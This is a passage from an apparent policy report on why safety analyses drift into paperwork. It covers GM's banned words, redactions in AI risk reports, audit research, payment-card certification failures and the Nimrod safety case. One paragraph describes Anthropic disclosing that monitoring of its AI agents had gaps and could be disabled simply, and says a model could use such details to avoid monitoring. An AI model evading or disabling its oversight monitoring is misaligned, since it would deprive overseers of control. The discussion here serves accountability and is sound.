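NHTSA (2014) attached slides from a January 2008 GM training session to the agreement. One slide lists "judgment words" for engineers to avoid in reports and presentations. AP's *GM recall investigation reveals banned words* puts the number at 68. Some are lurid, such as "deathtrap", "Hindenburg" and "rolling sarcophagus". But the list also includes words an engineer might well need, such as "dangerous", "defect", "failure", "problem", "safety" and "serious". According to AP, GM warned in the training document that "defect" could be "regarded as a legal admission".

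Some of the advice was good. The slides suggest replacing "failed" with "visible crack 25mm long", or with a description of a flame that grew to 100 mm in 15 seconds and then went out. They also compare comments from drivers of company cars. An engineer can do little with "Dangerous... almost caused accident", but can use a report that the wipers ran for three or four seconds and then stopped for seven or eight minutes. Earlier in the session, the engineers studied past recalls, and the slides give candid reasons for them, including late changes "driven by market need".

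Other substitutions removed information. The slides recommend "does not perform to design" in place of "defect", and "issue", "condition" or "matter" in place of "problem". A recall committee learns more from the length of a crack than from the word "failed", but it learns less from "does not perform to design" than from "defect", because the longer phrase could also describe a trivial fault such as a rattling ashtray.

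An AI company's lawyer could make both kinds of change to the paragraph about the model that scored 56. The lawyer could improve it by replacing "worryingly close to our threshold" with "56, with a 95% interval of 46 to 66", then make it worse by replacing "we cannot rule out that the model is above our threshold" with "the model did not reach our threshold". The lawyer might describe both edits as sticking to the facts.

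The slides make the legal motive fairly plain. They quote a DaimlerChrysler manager's memo that lawyers used against the company at trial. The memo warned that a safety survey could lend "product liability credence to a hypothesis we have long ignored". GM's engineers were supposed to learn not to write such things down, but they could also have concluded that DaimlerChrysler should not have ignored the hypothesis.

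Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, led GM's investigation into the recall. CNNMoney's *GM deleted references to engines stalling* (2014) reports his finding that the first draft of a 2005 service bulletin said the cars could "stall", and that GM removed the word before sending the bulletin to dealers and the regulator. This was two years before the training session, so the slides probably reflected an existing habit. The Vindicator's *Valukas’ GM faulty ignition switch report released* says he thought that training engineers to avoid such words contributed to the lack of urgency. Some employees took no notes at safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers did not want a paper trail. The investigators found no order against taking notes, so that belief alone seems to have stopped them.

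It is harder to say how much the missing words delayed the recall. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* (2015), Claire McCaskill said that a "culture of lawyering up" had killed customers, while Dean Heller put more weight on engineering failures. GM had not understood how its own car was built, and an engineer had changed the switch in 2006 without changing the part number. Freer language might have brought the problem sooner to someone who could work out that a stalled car might also lose its airbags, but the language alone would not have shown an engineer that connection.

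Fox Business' *GM to engineers* reports that US officials thought the documents showed a dangerous company culture. The NHTSA order required GM's new training to disavow "statements diluting the safety message", and that requirement continues after the order's three-year term ends. A regulator can require such training, but engineers will still know that a court may read what they write.

### Protecting candour

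Aviation has dealt with that fear by limiting the regulator's power to punish. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an approach clearance. Some weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain, but United had warned only its own pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then set up a confidential reporting system. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that licensed them, so NASA has run the system since 1976.

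NASA removes names before it shares what it has learned from the reports. The FAA does not use them to punish people, except in cases of accidents or crimes, and a pilot who files a report within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation. The FAA can still investigate a violation it learns about in another way.

Confidential near-miss reporting suits an AI company's employees better than the company itself. A pilot who reports a near miss usually has little to gain from hiding the hazard, but a company that writes a safety analysis has a product to sell. Engineers' confidential reports of near misses could still reveal problems the official analysis leaves out.

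American courts have been wary of protecting companies' written criticism of themselves. In *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), a federal court in Washington let a hospital withhold the minutes of staff meetings from a dead patient's estate. It reasoned that doctors would not criticise one another's work frankly if lawyers could read the minutes later. Some courts extended this "self-critical analysis privilege" to company reviews, but others rejected it or limited it severely. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), a federal appeals court refused to protect a shipping company's routine safety reviews from an injured seaman, because it thought companies had plenty of other reasons to carry them out.

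People injured by a product have good reason to oppose the privilege, because they often need to show what the company knew, and the best proof is usually in its own files. With a broad privilege, a company could discover a defect, write a candid memo about it, keep selling the product and stop a court from reading the memo. It could also send damaging material through a safety review just to make it secret.

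A narrower rule could stop lawyers from using an author's written doubts as proof of fault, while leaving test results, logs and decisions open to regulators and courts. The protection could also lapse if the company ignored a serious risk it had identified. Authors would still worry about how a court would apply these limits, so they would remain somewhat reluctant to write down their doubts.

SB 53's good-faith exception protects an honest author who turns out to have been too optimistic, but it does not cover the risk that someone will quote an author's accurate but alarming sentence in a lawsuit after an accident.

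The law may already influence how AI companies divide up their documents. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary safety framework, uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and leaves the definitions in laws such as SB 53 to separate compliance documents. This could make the company's risk reports more candid, because the people writing them don't have to fit their reasoning to a statute. However, SB 53's ban on misleading statements isn't limited to compliance documents, so lawyers have reason to read the risk reports too.

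The policy also describes the targets in the company's safety roadmap as public goals rather than "hard commitments". SB 53 penalizes companies for breaking their frameworks, which gives any company a motive to promise less, though that may not have been Anthropic's motive. Anthropic explains its wider retreat from unilateral promises by arguing that if careful companies pause alone, the least careful will set the pace.

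A company that sells shares to the public must also consider securities law, because investors can sue if its prospectus omits material facts or makes false statements. The safest response is often to list every conceivable risk, which leaves little out but doesn't show which risks are large.

### Redactions

A redaction is an omission that the author discloses. Anthropic (2025) published a pilot report on sabotage risk, the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 would act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. The company said it removed some passages from the public version because they could help people misuse AI, and others because they were commercially sensitive and had too little public benefit to justify publishing them. Anthropic's technical employees could read the full text, as could the outside reviewer, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

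Anthropic asked METR to judge the redactions in its sabotage risk report as well as the argument. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) considers what the company removed, whether its stated reasons were sound, whether it weighed those reasons fairly against the public interest, and whether the missing text mattered to any of METR's disagreements with the report. The removed text mostly concerned how Anthropic filters data, trains its models and conducts internal research. METR found the redactions relatively small and, on balance, justified.

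A few of the omissions mattered to METR's conclusions. Anthropic had withheld evidence about how much Opus 4 could differ in capability from an earlier model, including an estimate of the increase in training compute. It had also withheld details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR agreed that this information should stay secret but recommended that Anthropic summarise it, and the final version described what kind of information METR had seen.

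A redaction could hide either a trade secret or a damaging result. METR confirmed that each redaction was marked where it occurred, and it drew on the withheld details when it agreed that the report also applied to Opus 4.1. A reader who trusts METR can therefore think it much less likely that the redactions hide a damaging result.

The 2026 version of Anthropic's policy lists grounds for redaction that include legal compliance, intellectual property, public safety and privacy. The company promises to disclose every redaction in the public version and to try to give a brief reason, though it warns that the reason will often be very general. The table of contents in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists one appendix only as "[Appendix redacted]", so a reader can't tell what it was about.

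Under the policy, at least 200 employees receive the unredacted report, and staff with ordinary clearance receive one with minimal redactions. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with a role in Anthropic's governance, also receive the report. Outside reviewers get everything except what the company must withhold to obey the law or preserve its legal rights. According to a footnote, this exception does not let Anthropic withhold a passage from them just because it is sensitive or might leak. METR has had this kind of access several times. It reviewed an unredacted report on Claude Opus 4.6, according to METR (2026), and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) mentions five passages that METR could read but the public could not.

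Outside review is required only when a report covers a model capable of automating AI research and is "significantly redacted", meaning that a reader of the public version could not meaningfully assess whether she agrees with its conclusions. The chief executive, the officer responsible for the policy, the board or the trust can each decide that a report meets that description, and three of these four have a stake in how the report looks. The trust can also request a review in any other case, and employees who have read the full text can object if the public version leaves out too much.

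The case for secrecy is strongest when describing a weakness would help someone exploit it. A security blogger's review, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), gives an example. In the public version of its report, Anthropic disclosed that the monitoring of its own AI agents had gaps and could be disabled in simple ways. It described the specific weaknesses only in the unredacted version, to keep them out of search engines and future models' training data. A model could use such a list to avoid monitoring as easily as a human attacker could. Readers still learned that the monitoring was incomplete, which was probably the most important thing for them to know.

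Another redaction in the August report is harder for readers to allow for. The report lists ten controls that protect Anthropic's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), such as requiring two people to approve access. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of these controls without saying which. If every control was equally likely to have a redacted caveat, an argument that relies on two of them has an 87% chance of relying on at least one that does. Some of the caveats may be trivial, and identifying the six controls might show a thief where to start. But a reader has to lower her confidence in all ten, unless a reviewer she trusts has said how serious the caveats are.

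Unmarked omissions are more worrying, because a reader cannot allow for a gap she doesn't know about. In the pilot that led to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), companies could withdraw silently at any point before approving the use of their non-public information. They could also redact that information, and METR disclosed a redaction only when it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. The unravelling argument fails when companies can withdraw silently, because readers can't infer anything from a company's absence unless they know it took part. METR said that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability, and it thought the terms were better than earlier ones that required a company's approval of certain evaluation reports. Outside evaluators also argue about what they may publish, though Sato, a METR employee, wrote that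 the material missing from one report involving OpenAI had not affected its conclusions.

The August report also disclosed a good deal of bad news, including that about 50,000 contractors had used Anthropic's models for eleven months without the filters that block help with biological weapons. The same fault had switched off the logging that might have revealed the problem. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that he would have expected mistakes at least this bad, but not that the company would disclose them. He found the report moderately reassuring "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it."

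Admissions like this are some evidence for that presumption. Suppose a candid company would publish such a failure 80% of the time and a secretive one 10% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 8, so a reader who had thought the two equally likely should now be 89% confident that the company is candid. An admission is weaker evidence if journalists or a regulator were about to force it. A company can also be open about a fault it has fixed while keeping quiet about one it hasn't, so candour about the filters is weaker evidence of candour about unsolved problems.

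## Why does compliance work drift towards paperwork, and what has security shown?

A safety analysis can stop reflecting the real danger even when nobody leaves anything out on purpose. Organisations that must satisfy inspectors tend to put more and more of their effort into documents, and sociologists have been trying to explain why since the 1970s. Computer security offers some of the clearest tests of how this shift affects inspections, because a researcher can plant a flaw in a system and see whether an inspector finds it.

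### From the hazard to the record

Risk is hard to inspect. An auditor who spends three days at a chemical plant will almost certainly see no accident, however badly the plant is run. She needs something she can check in that time, so the manager shows her maintenance logs, training certificates and a signed procedure for entering a tank. At first these are decent evidence, because a plant that trains its workers usually has the certificates. She finds that four have expired and asks the manager to fix this. He can retrain the four workers or gather them for ten minutes to sign a sheet, and she will see the same records next year either way. After a few audits, all the certificates are up to date, but they are weaker evidence of training than they used to be.

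This can happen without anyone being cynical. Suppose a safety engineer at the plant has one free afternoon. She could complete some overdue records, which would remove a 50% chance of a bad audit finding this year, or look into an odd pressure reading, which would remove a 1% chance of a serious accident. If the accident would do 1,000 times as much harm as the finding, looking into the reading prevents 20 times as much expected harm. But the accident might hurt her own career only 20 times as much as the finding, since many people would share the blame. In that case, completing the records prevents two and a half times as much expected harm to her career.

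Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, described this pattern in *The Audit Explosion* (1994), when British governments were extending audits from company accounts to public services such as hospitals and universities. An auditor can't watch all the work in a large organisation, so she checks the organisation's own system for controlling it. Power argued that managers then have to make the work auditable by breaking it into steps that leave a record, and that people start to neglect work that leaves none.

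In *The Audit Society* (1997), Power described two ways auditing can go wrong. An organisation can set up a department to deal with auditors so that everyone else carries on as before, or the auditors' priorities can come to determine how the work itself is done. The second is probably worse for a safety analysis, because a team that thinks the auditor's form is the analysis stops discussing hazards. In the first case, the team wastes some time on the form but still discusses hazards separately. Power's books are more interpretation than measurement, so they are a better guide to how audits fail than to how often they do.

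Keeping auditors away from the work is a form of decoupling, the separation of an organisation's formal documents from its actual work. In the classic account, *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that a school or hospital survives partly by looking the way governments and the public expect, so it adopts the expected departments, plans and procedures. Staff quietly work around the ones that get in the way. Managers avoid inspecting closely enough to find out, and outsiders mostly assume good faith.

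Decoupling paperwork from practice can protect good work from a foolish rule. A nurse who fills in a badly designed form but ignores it when looking after the patient is doing the right thing. But a careless nurse's form looks the same, so an outsider who sees only the forms can't tell the two nurses apart.

In March 2012 the Fair Labor Association, which monitors working conditions, inspected three Chinese factories operated by Foxconn, a supplier to Apple. ISHN's *Fatal flaws of foreign factory audits* reports that one of them, in Shenzhen, had a certified health and safety management system. The factory had no programme for locking machines off during repairs. Its health and safety committee consisted only of managers and never met, but it would still have satisfied a certifier who asked only whether a committee existed.

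Public regulators can also settle for documents. California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, handles some complaints by asking the employer in writing to address the alleged hazards. In July 2025 the California State Auditor reported that the agency often closed these cases without enough evidence that the employer had addressed all the hazards.

Some documents concern disasters so unfamiliar that there is hardly any actual work to compare them with. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke studied plans for cleaning up huge oil spills, evacuating Long Island after a nuclear accident and surviving a nuclear war, and called them "fantasy documents". The oil industry, for example, had promised in its response plan that equipment would reach the scene of a spill within about five hours. When the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground off Alaska in 1989, the equipment took more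 than twelve hours to arrive.

Clarke didn't think the planners were lying. They had almost no experience of the disaster they were planning for, so they reasoned from something familiar, such as evacuating a coast before a hurricane. The comparison made the plan look expert, which helped its sponsors argue that they had the danger under control.

AI risk analysts reason similarly when they treat 100 laboratory problems as a stand-in for making a biological weapon. They could test the comparison by checking whether people who do well on the problems also do well on a longer, harmless laboratory project.

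### What auditors ask people to fix

The safety researcher Ben Hutchinson has studied how plans and controls build false confidence in high-risk workplaces. An inquiry found similar false confidence in the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire in flight in 2006. In *Audit Masquerade* (2024), Hutchinson, Sidney Dekker and Andrew Rae examined 327 corrective actions from safety audits. These are the steps an organisation must take in response to an auditor's findings, such as fitting a guard to a machine or rewriting a form. They concluded that audits provide "comfort rather than treatment for serious safety problems".

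Counting corrective actions is a sensible way to test Power's theory, because the actions show what an audit leads people to work on. But the counts are easy to misread, because one machine guard may prevent more injuries than fifty corrected forms, and a rewritten procedure can change how people do physical work. A list of actions also doesn't show whether anyone carried them out.

*Experience feedback committees* gives a rough idea of how many physical changes to expect when no auditor is involved. It describes 206 corrective actions that hospital departments chose after reviewing their own incidents. Only 8% improved a device, while 34% reorganised the work, 30% wrote or revised a procedure and 22% trained staff. So people responding to incidents in their own departments also chose procedures much more often than equipment, perhaps because procedures are cheap and within their power to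 change. If an audit produced the same proportions, its results would not be unusually weighted towards paperwork.

*Preventing fatal accidents in construction through the management of barriers* describes a field test on two building projects, in which the client's staff audited 12 construction activities against checklists of protections against fatal accidents. Of the 144 items they checked, 44 fell short, and 40 of those involved inadequate documents. That figure partly reflects where the auditors had to look, because the checklists called for documents wherever observation and interviews couldn't settle whether a protection was adequate. A missing document might mean that the protection was missing too, or that somebody had installed it and not written it down. The count treats both cases the same, although they pose very different risks to workers.

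Deaths would be a better measure of safety than documents, but deaths have many causes. *Twice as likely to die* (Wassenaar, 2024) starts from a New Zealand law that made company directors and other officers verify that their organisations manage safety properly, which many do through audits. From 2016 to 2022, New Zealand's rate of work-related deaths was about twice Australia's and seven times Britain's. Wassenaar suggests several reasons why the audits may have failed, including generic criteria that don't fit a company's real hazards and a shortage of experienced auditors.

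These reasons are plausible, but the death rates can't establish them. New Zealand modelled its law on Australian and British ones, so a duty to verify can hardly explain why its death rate is higher than Australia's. The countries also have different industries, and a single volcanic eruption in 2019 raised New Zealand's average by killing 22 people at a tourist site.

### When audits improve the work

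*Understanding how and why audits work* (Hut-Mossel, Ahaus and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 85 papers on hospital audits to find out when they led to better care. It found that audits imposed from outside get staff interested in quality. People who have to collect the data start to notice problems, and improvement continues for a while after the auditors leave, then levels off. A focus group that discussed the findings thought this happened after about three years. In one of the reviewed studies, staff complained about going through the same organisational questions in a fourth round, and few thought another round worthwhile without major changes.

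A levelling off could mean that staff have learned to treat audits as a formality, or that they dealt with the easy problems first. In either case, the earlier gains may last. For frontier AI, where state-mandated audits have not yet begun, even three years of improvement would be valuable, although a company's models change so much in that time that auditors may find new problems each year.

Audits also changed who could raise a problem. Hut-Mossel and colleagues found that staff used audit data in arguments with their leaders, and that an audit made it acceptable to criticise a colleague, even a senior one. In one organisation, staff from different sites began a self-assessment in three groups that barely spoke to one another, but by the end they were sitting together and exchanging protocols. These effects don't require a clever auditor. In the invented AI company, an engineer who wants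 another week of elicitation may lose the argument with a launch manager nine days before release. She has a better chance if she can point out that last year's auditor criticised the company for stopping early.

Audits that staff started themselves were more likely to bring lasting change, but even these could shift attention from care to record-keeping. In one hospital, junior doctors checked the notes of 100 discharged patients and found that only 55% documented any contact with the patient's own doctor. They challenged their colleagues to reach 80%, which the colleagues could do either by making more phone calls or by writing down the calls they already made.

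*Important factors for effective patient safety governance auditing* warns that staff who see an audit purely as a means of control may treat it as a box-ticking exercise, and that they participate more when they can learn from it. Learning from audits is harder for catastrophic AI risk. A hospital treats thousands of patients, so an audit team can see within months whether a change worked. Catastrophes are too rare to give an AI company that kind of feedback, though it can see how often testers get past its safeguards.

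The most ambitious case for compulsory safety management comes from aviation, nuclear power and rail. *Culture follows structure*, by HSSIB, the body that investigates safety failures in English healthcare, credits these industries with transformative reductions in harm after they built safety management into their formal structure and regulators required it. On this view, some useless paperwork is tolerable. However, engineering and training improved over the same decades, so it is hard to tell how much of the reduction came from the formal systems. HSSIB also wants checks that show whether controls work rather than checks that only reassure, but the drift towards paperwork began because the two are hard to tell apart.

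### Certified but insecure

A security certificate is useful only if meeting the standard makes a system safer and the certifier can tell whether the system meets it. Researchers have tested both conditions and found problems with each.

*Compliance Cautions* (Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues, 2020) examined what could still go wrong at an organisation that followed a security standard exactly. It covered three American standards, for federal tax information, payment cards and the electric grid. Six researchers read the tax standard line by line, and smaller groups read the others. They kept only the problems their group agreed on unanimously, which left 148. Some rules would expose sensitive data, and others were impossible to enforce as written. In places, the standards left out necessary steps or were so vague that two careful readers could do different things.

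The researchers then showed 49 of the problems to four people who worked with the standards, including a co-author of the electric grid standard. These experts confirmed 36 from their own experience, thought 10 could plausibly occur elsewhere and rejected three. Since their jobs depended on the standards, they had some reason to defend them. Stevens and colleagues prioritised the most serious of the 148 problems when choosing the 49, so the experts might not have confirmed the same share of the rest.

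All four experts in the study had seen auditors go through standards line by line, although the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which publishes much of the American guidance, insists that its programmes were never meant to be used as checklists. A stronger objection is that the study had no comparison group. An organisation that follows a flawed standard may still be much safer than one that follows none.

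Stevens and colleagues also report that many organisations tidy up their security before an audit and neglect it afterwards. Some have rearranged their networks so that fewer systems fall within the auditor's scope. This could improve security if it isolates the sensitive systems, or it could just move the danger to systems that nobody checks. One participating organisation had 10% of its workforce doing only compliance work. None of the three standards had a clear route for reporting a flaw in the standard itself, although the researchers did get one change made to the payment card rules.

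An AI company that writes its own safety framework could correct a flaw much faster. If an engineer realises that a threshold of 60 is too lenient, her employer can change it without waiting for an industry-wide committee. But the company can also raise the threshold just as quickly when a model is about to cross it.

In a well-known case, auditors certified that the American retailer Target met the payment card standard in September 2013, and two months later a breach there exposed 40 million payment cards. One case proves little, because large retailers generally have to comply with the standard, and some of them would be breached even if certification were very reliable.

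In *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020) built an online shop called BuggyCart in which they could switch 35 security flaws on and off. They then paid six commercial scanning services, costing from about $250 to $2,995 a year, to check it. Scanners examine a website from outside, so they could have found only 29 of the flaws and not the other six, such as storing passwords insecurely.

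All six services certified the shop while it still had major flaws. None of the approved scanning vendors detected three common kinds of weakness in web applications, including SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into an ordinary form. At least five of the six services broke the industry's scanning guidelines. Some certified the shop even after finding a database that anyone on the internet could reach, which the guidelines treat as an automatic failure.

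The missed weaknesses and the ignored database need different remedies. Rahaman and colleagues also tried four general-purpose web scanners, which missed most of the same application weaknesses, so at least part of the problem is that these are hard to find from outside. Better tools or deeper access would help. That difficulty doesn't explain why a service would find an open database and still issue a certificate. The service may be protecting its income, since the merchants it certifies pay for its scans.

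To see whether real shops had similar problems, the researchers built a scanner that wouldn't disrupt live websites and ran it on 1,203 of them. They found at least one violation of the standard on 94% of the sites, and a violation serious enough to disqualify the site on 86%. A violation doesn't mean a site has been broken into, and an automated tool makes some mistakes, but the figures are too high for a few errors to explain. The researchers did not test the on-site audits that the largest merchants need, which may be better because the auditor can look at the database and talk to the staff. Most online merchants never have an on-site audit, and rely on a scan and a questionnaire that they fill in themselves.

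AI companies' analyses have weaknesses in both places. The threshold of 60 might be wrong, the kind of fault Stevens and colleagues found in standards. Or the score of 56 might be well below what the model can really do, and a certifier who accepts it would then repeat the scanners' mistake. As with BuggyCart, a company or regulator could test an AI auditor before trusting her by giving her an evaluation with known faults, such as a test harness that cuts off the model's answers too early, and counting how many she reports.

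### Analysing threats for a regulator

Some security analysis is done for a regulator rather than for a certificate. Medical device regulators require manufacturers to do threat modelling, which means working out how an attacker could misuse a system and what would stop the attack. The result is close to what this report calls a safety analysis, because an attack on an insulin pump can kill someone.

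In *There are rabbit holes I want to go down*, Thompson, McLaughlin and colleagues (2024) interviewed 12 security experts who work on medical devices and gave them example devices to analyse. The experts brainstormed threats and defences together rather than working through a list of threats in order, and they used descriptions of how doctors and patients would use a device to decide what mattered most. They regarded patient safety as critical, but it was unclear how to build it into the security analysis. The researchers' recommendations, set out on a poster, include a free-flowing process, closer links with the separate work on safety risks, and a prompt to consider attacks that could harm many patients at once.

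Regulators usually find an analysis easier to review when it follows a fixed order. In a table with one row for each component and one column for each type of attack, they can spot an empty cell at a glance. The table is little help to an expert who notices, while thinking about how a nurse updates a medical device, that two harmless-looking weaknesses are dangerous together. She has to decide which row the finding belongs in, and if her employer only gives her time to complete the table, she may leave it out.

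The title comes from an expert who wanted to follow up ideas but was not allowed to. A deadline or a budget could impose that restriction as easily as a regulator. Thompson and colleagues conducted 12 interviews and had no comparison group working without regulation, so they can show how experts prefer to think, but not that the regulator's requirements made anyone's analysis worse. A form can also help by making people consider something they would have missed, as with the prompt about harm to many patients.

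### One document or two?

If the format that best helps experts think differs from the one regulators find easiest to read, a company might reasonably write two documents. The engineers would keep a working analysis full of half-finished ideas, and someone else would prepare a submission for the regulator. Many companies probably do this already without planning to. Anthropic does it deliberately, by keeping its voluntary risk policy separate from its legal compliance documents.

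Compliance paperwork can stop matching the security it describes. In March 2025 the US Department of Justice announced that MORSECORP, a defence contractor, would pay $4.6 million to settle allegations about its cybersecurity. The company had to report how well it met a federal security standard, on a scale from −203 to 110, and in 2021 it reported 104. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its score was −142. The company did not correct the official figure until June 2023, nearly a year later and three months after it received a subpoena.

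A single document would have prevented that. It is also more likely to be corrected, because people fix errors in documents they use. If the engineers rely on the same page that the regulator reads, somebody will complain when it is out of date, whereas a submission that nobody opens between audits can stay wrong for years. A small company with one product and few staff would probably do best with a single document, if only because it would struggle to keep two consistent.

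But a single document has to be fit for a regulator and possibly a court, so lawyers will edit it and engineers will learn what to leave out. General Motors employees who took no notes at safety meetings still talked about what they knew, so the company had a cautious written account and a franker one that existed only in people's heads. Requiring everyone to use one document may still leave a company with two accounts, and make it impossible for anyone outside to read the franker one.

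In the case of the model that scored 56 against a threshold of 60, a release committee given only the cautious document reads "The model did not reach our threshold" and doesn't learn that elicitation was unfinished unless someone mentions it in the meeting. If there are two documents, the committee reads that the score was still climbing, while the regulator gets the cautious sentence. The committee acts months before the regulator and is the only one of the two that can still delay the launch without much disruption, so if only one can have the full account, it should be the committee.

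That argument for two documents is weaker if the committee knows that no outsider will ever see the frank one, because it can then read about the unfinished elicitation and launch anyway without facing awkward questions. Two documents also make deliberate deception easier to organise, because the people who write the submission may not know what they are leaving out. But written accounts that differ leave evidence. Investigators can compare a consultant's −142 with an official 104, which they couldn't do if the consultant had given the figure only in conversation.

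So a single cautious account is probably the greater danger when outsiders can get at the working analysis, and two diverging accounts when they can't. It would be better for the company to write a frank working analysis, draw a shorter submission from it, and give the auditor the right to read both. Each claim in the submission would cite the part of the working analysis that supports it, and the company would have to explain any difference between the two documents' conclusions.

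Financial auditors have a method for comparing two such records. They pick entries in the accounts and look for the invoices behind them, which reveals invented entries. They also pick invoices and look for the matching entries, which reveals omissions. An auditor of a safety analysis who did only the first check would confirm that the model had scored 56. To learn that the score was still rising, she would have to pick out concerns from the engineers' notes and check which ones appeared in the submission.

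If the auditor is given the notes, engineers who know she will read them may begin to write for her. The working analysis would then drift as the submission did, and the engineers would start a third account elsewhere. An auditor can slow this by relying less on documents of any kind. Wassenaar recommends that auditors compare written procedures with what they see people do and what they hear from groups of workers, an approach she takes from Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae. At an AI company, the auditor could choose five of the 100 laboratory problems, sit beside an engineer while the model attempts them again, and ask what the engineer would try next with another week.

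## Have safety cases made dangerous systems safer, and does the method suit AI?

A safety case is meant to keep safety analysis from turning into paperwork, because its author has to argue that a system is acceptably safe, not just file certificates. British regulators have relied on safety cases for decades, most famously in offshore oil, and some AI companies have adopted the idea. Many experts believe the method works, but hardly anyone has tested it. One safety case became notorious after the aircraft it covered exploded.

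### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) explains the method using the example of an insulin infusion pump. The top-level claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. The safety case has to define these terms, so it cites the design document to identify the pump and the user's guide to define routine use. "Adequately safe" means the manufacturer has reduced every risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Under British law, the manufacturer must take any effective precaution unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

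The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. The author argues that the pump is adequately safe if its makers have found every credible hazard and controlled each one. The makers' hazard log lists low blood sugar, high blood sugar, and infection. She makes a smaller claim about each hazard, then keeps dividing these claims until she can support each one directly with evidence, such as measurements of the doses the pump delivers.

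An argument like this can fail even if all the evidence is accurate. A defeater is a specific reason why a claim might be false or its evidence might not support it. Suppose the author claims that the pump never gives a double dose. A hospital's record of a double dose would rebut the claim. If someone discovered that the test bench couldn't measure a dose that large, the claim might still be true, but the tests would no longer support it. Hawkins calls this kind of challenge undercutting.

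He raises five challenges to the pump's safety case. The manufactured pump may differ from its design, users may modify it, they may ignore the guide, and the hazard log may be incomplete. Finally, earlier pumps caused allergic reactions, which the log omits. The author can quickly add allergic reactions to the log, but she also needs to know why the engineers missed them. Hawkins would have her examine how they searched for hazards and give users a way to report new ones.

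### Piper Alpha

Britain began requiring safety cases for nuclear plants after a reactor fire at Windscale in 1957. The method spread to offshore oil because of Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform that exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. The disaster began when the night shift restarted a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. The platform had a permit system for passing on such information, but workers did not follow it reliably.

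Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, concluded that detailed rules were not enough. An operator could obey a rule about equipment without working out how a fire might spread on its own platform. Under regulations that took effect in 1993, each operator had to send the regulator a safety case for every installation, showing how it managed safety and what it had done, or would do, to reduce the risk of a major accident. After November 30, 1995, operators could not legally run an installation until the regulator had accepted its safety case.

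*Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) reports that Cullen thought a company should write a safety case mainly to assure itself that it had looked for the dangers systematically, and secondarily to satisfy the regulator. He was relying on something close to the sharpening hypothesis, since the regulator's review would give the company a reason to do work that it needed anyway.

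### The Nimrod

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Helmand province in Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in the lower fuselage. The crew couldn't reach the fire, and that part of the aircraft had no automatic system to put it out. The aircraft exploded, killing all 14 people on board.

The RAF had accepted a safety case for the Nimrod not long before the aircraft was destroyed. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, published his findings as *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. According to his later account, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), the RAF outsourced the safety case to the aircraft's manufacturers, who took four years and charged several hundred thousand pounds. None of the crews or engineers at the Nimrod's base helped to write it, and very few knew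 that it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation, although 40% of the risks in it had not been properly dealt with. One of these was the danger that destroyed the aircraft, which came from fuel pipes running close to pipes at around 400 degrees. The safety case also did not address the missing fire suppression system.

*The Nimrod Review* blamed much of this on a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who believe an aircraft is safe will see a safety case as a matter of writing down the reasons. Fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s should have caused alarm, but everyone had got used to them.

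Thirty years of flying was weaker evidence than it seemed. If the fleet had a 2% chance each year of a fatal fire of this kind, it would still have a 55% chance of getting through 30 years without one. The RAF had also started to use the aircraft differently, flying them hard over Kosovo, Iraq and Afghanistan, and it repeatedly postponed their retirement while they became harder to maintain.

Haddon-Cave found a dozen faults in military safety cases generally. They were too long, partly because consultants wanted to justify their invoices, and their language was obscure. Writers gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and the documents cost too much for the risks they covered. The armed forces routinely paid outsiders to write them, some of whom had never seen the aircraft, and left out the people who flew and repaired it. For older aircraft, the writers searched decades-old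 design papers and ignored the effects of age. They wrote to comply with a requirement, and they argued that the aircraft was safe instead of asking what might make it unsafe. Auditors checked the process rather than the substance, and the finished documents went unused.

He still called safety cases invaluable when people use them properly, and his review concluded that a competent one would have saved the Nimrod. He wanted the armed forces to write their own, with a major role for front-line staff, and to keep them short and easy to understand. He also proposed renaming the document a "Risk Case" to remind people that its purpose was to manage risk, not to assume safety.

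The name "Risk Case" did not last, and the Ministry of Defence still has a procedure for producing a "Safety Case". Some of the faults also remain. Inge, Gardner and Brooking (2024) complain that engineers still too often add a safety case to a finished product, and that many of the people who write safety cases are consultants. The new name might prompt a writer to ask a better question, but a company that wants to launch a product could still write a reassuring Risk Case.

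### Does arguing for safety create bias?

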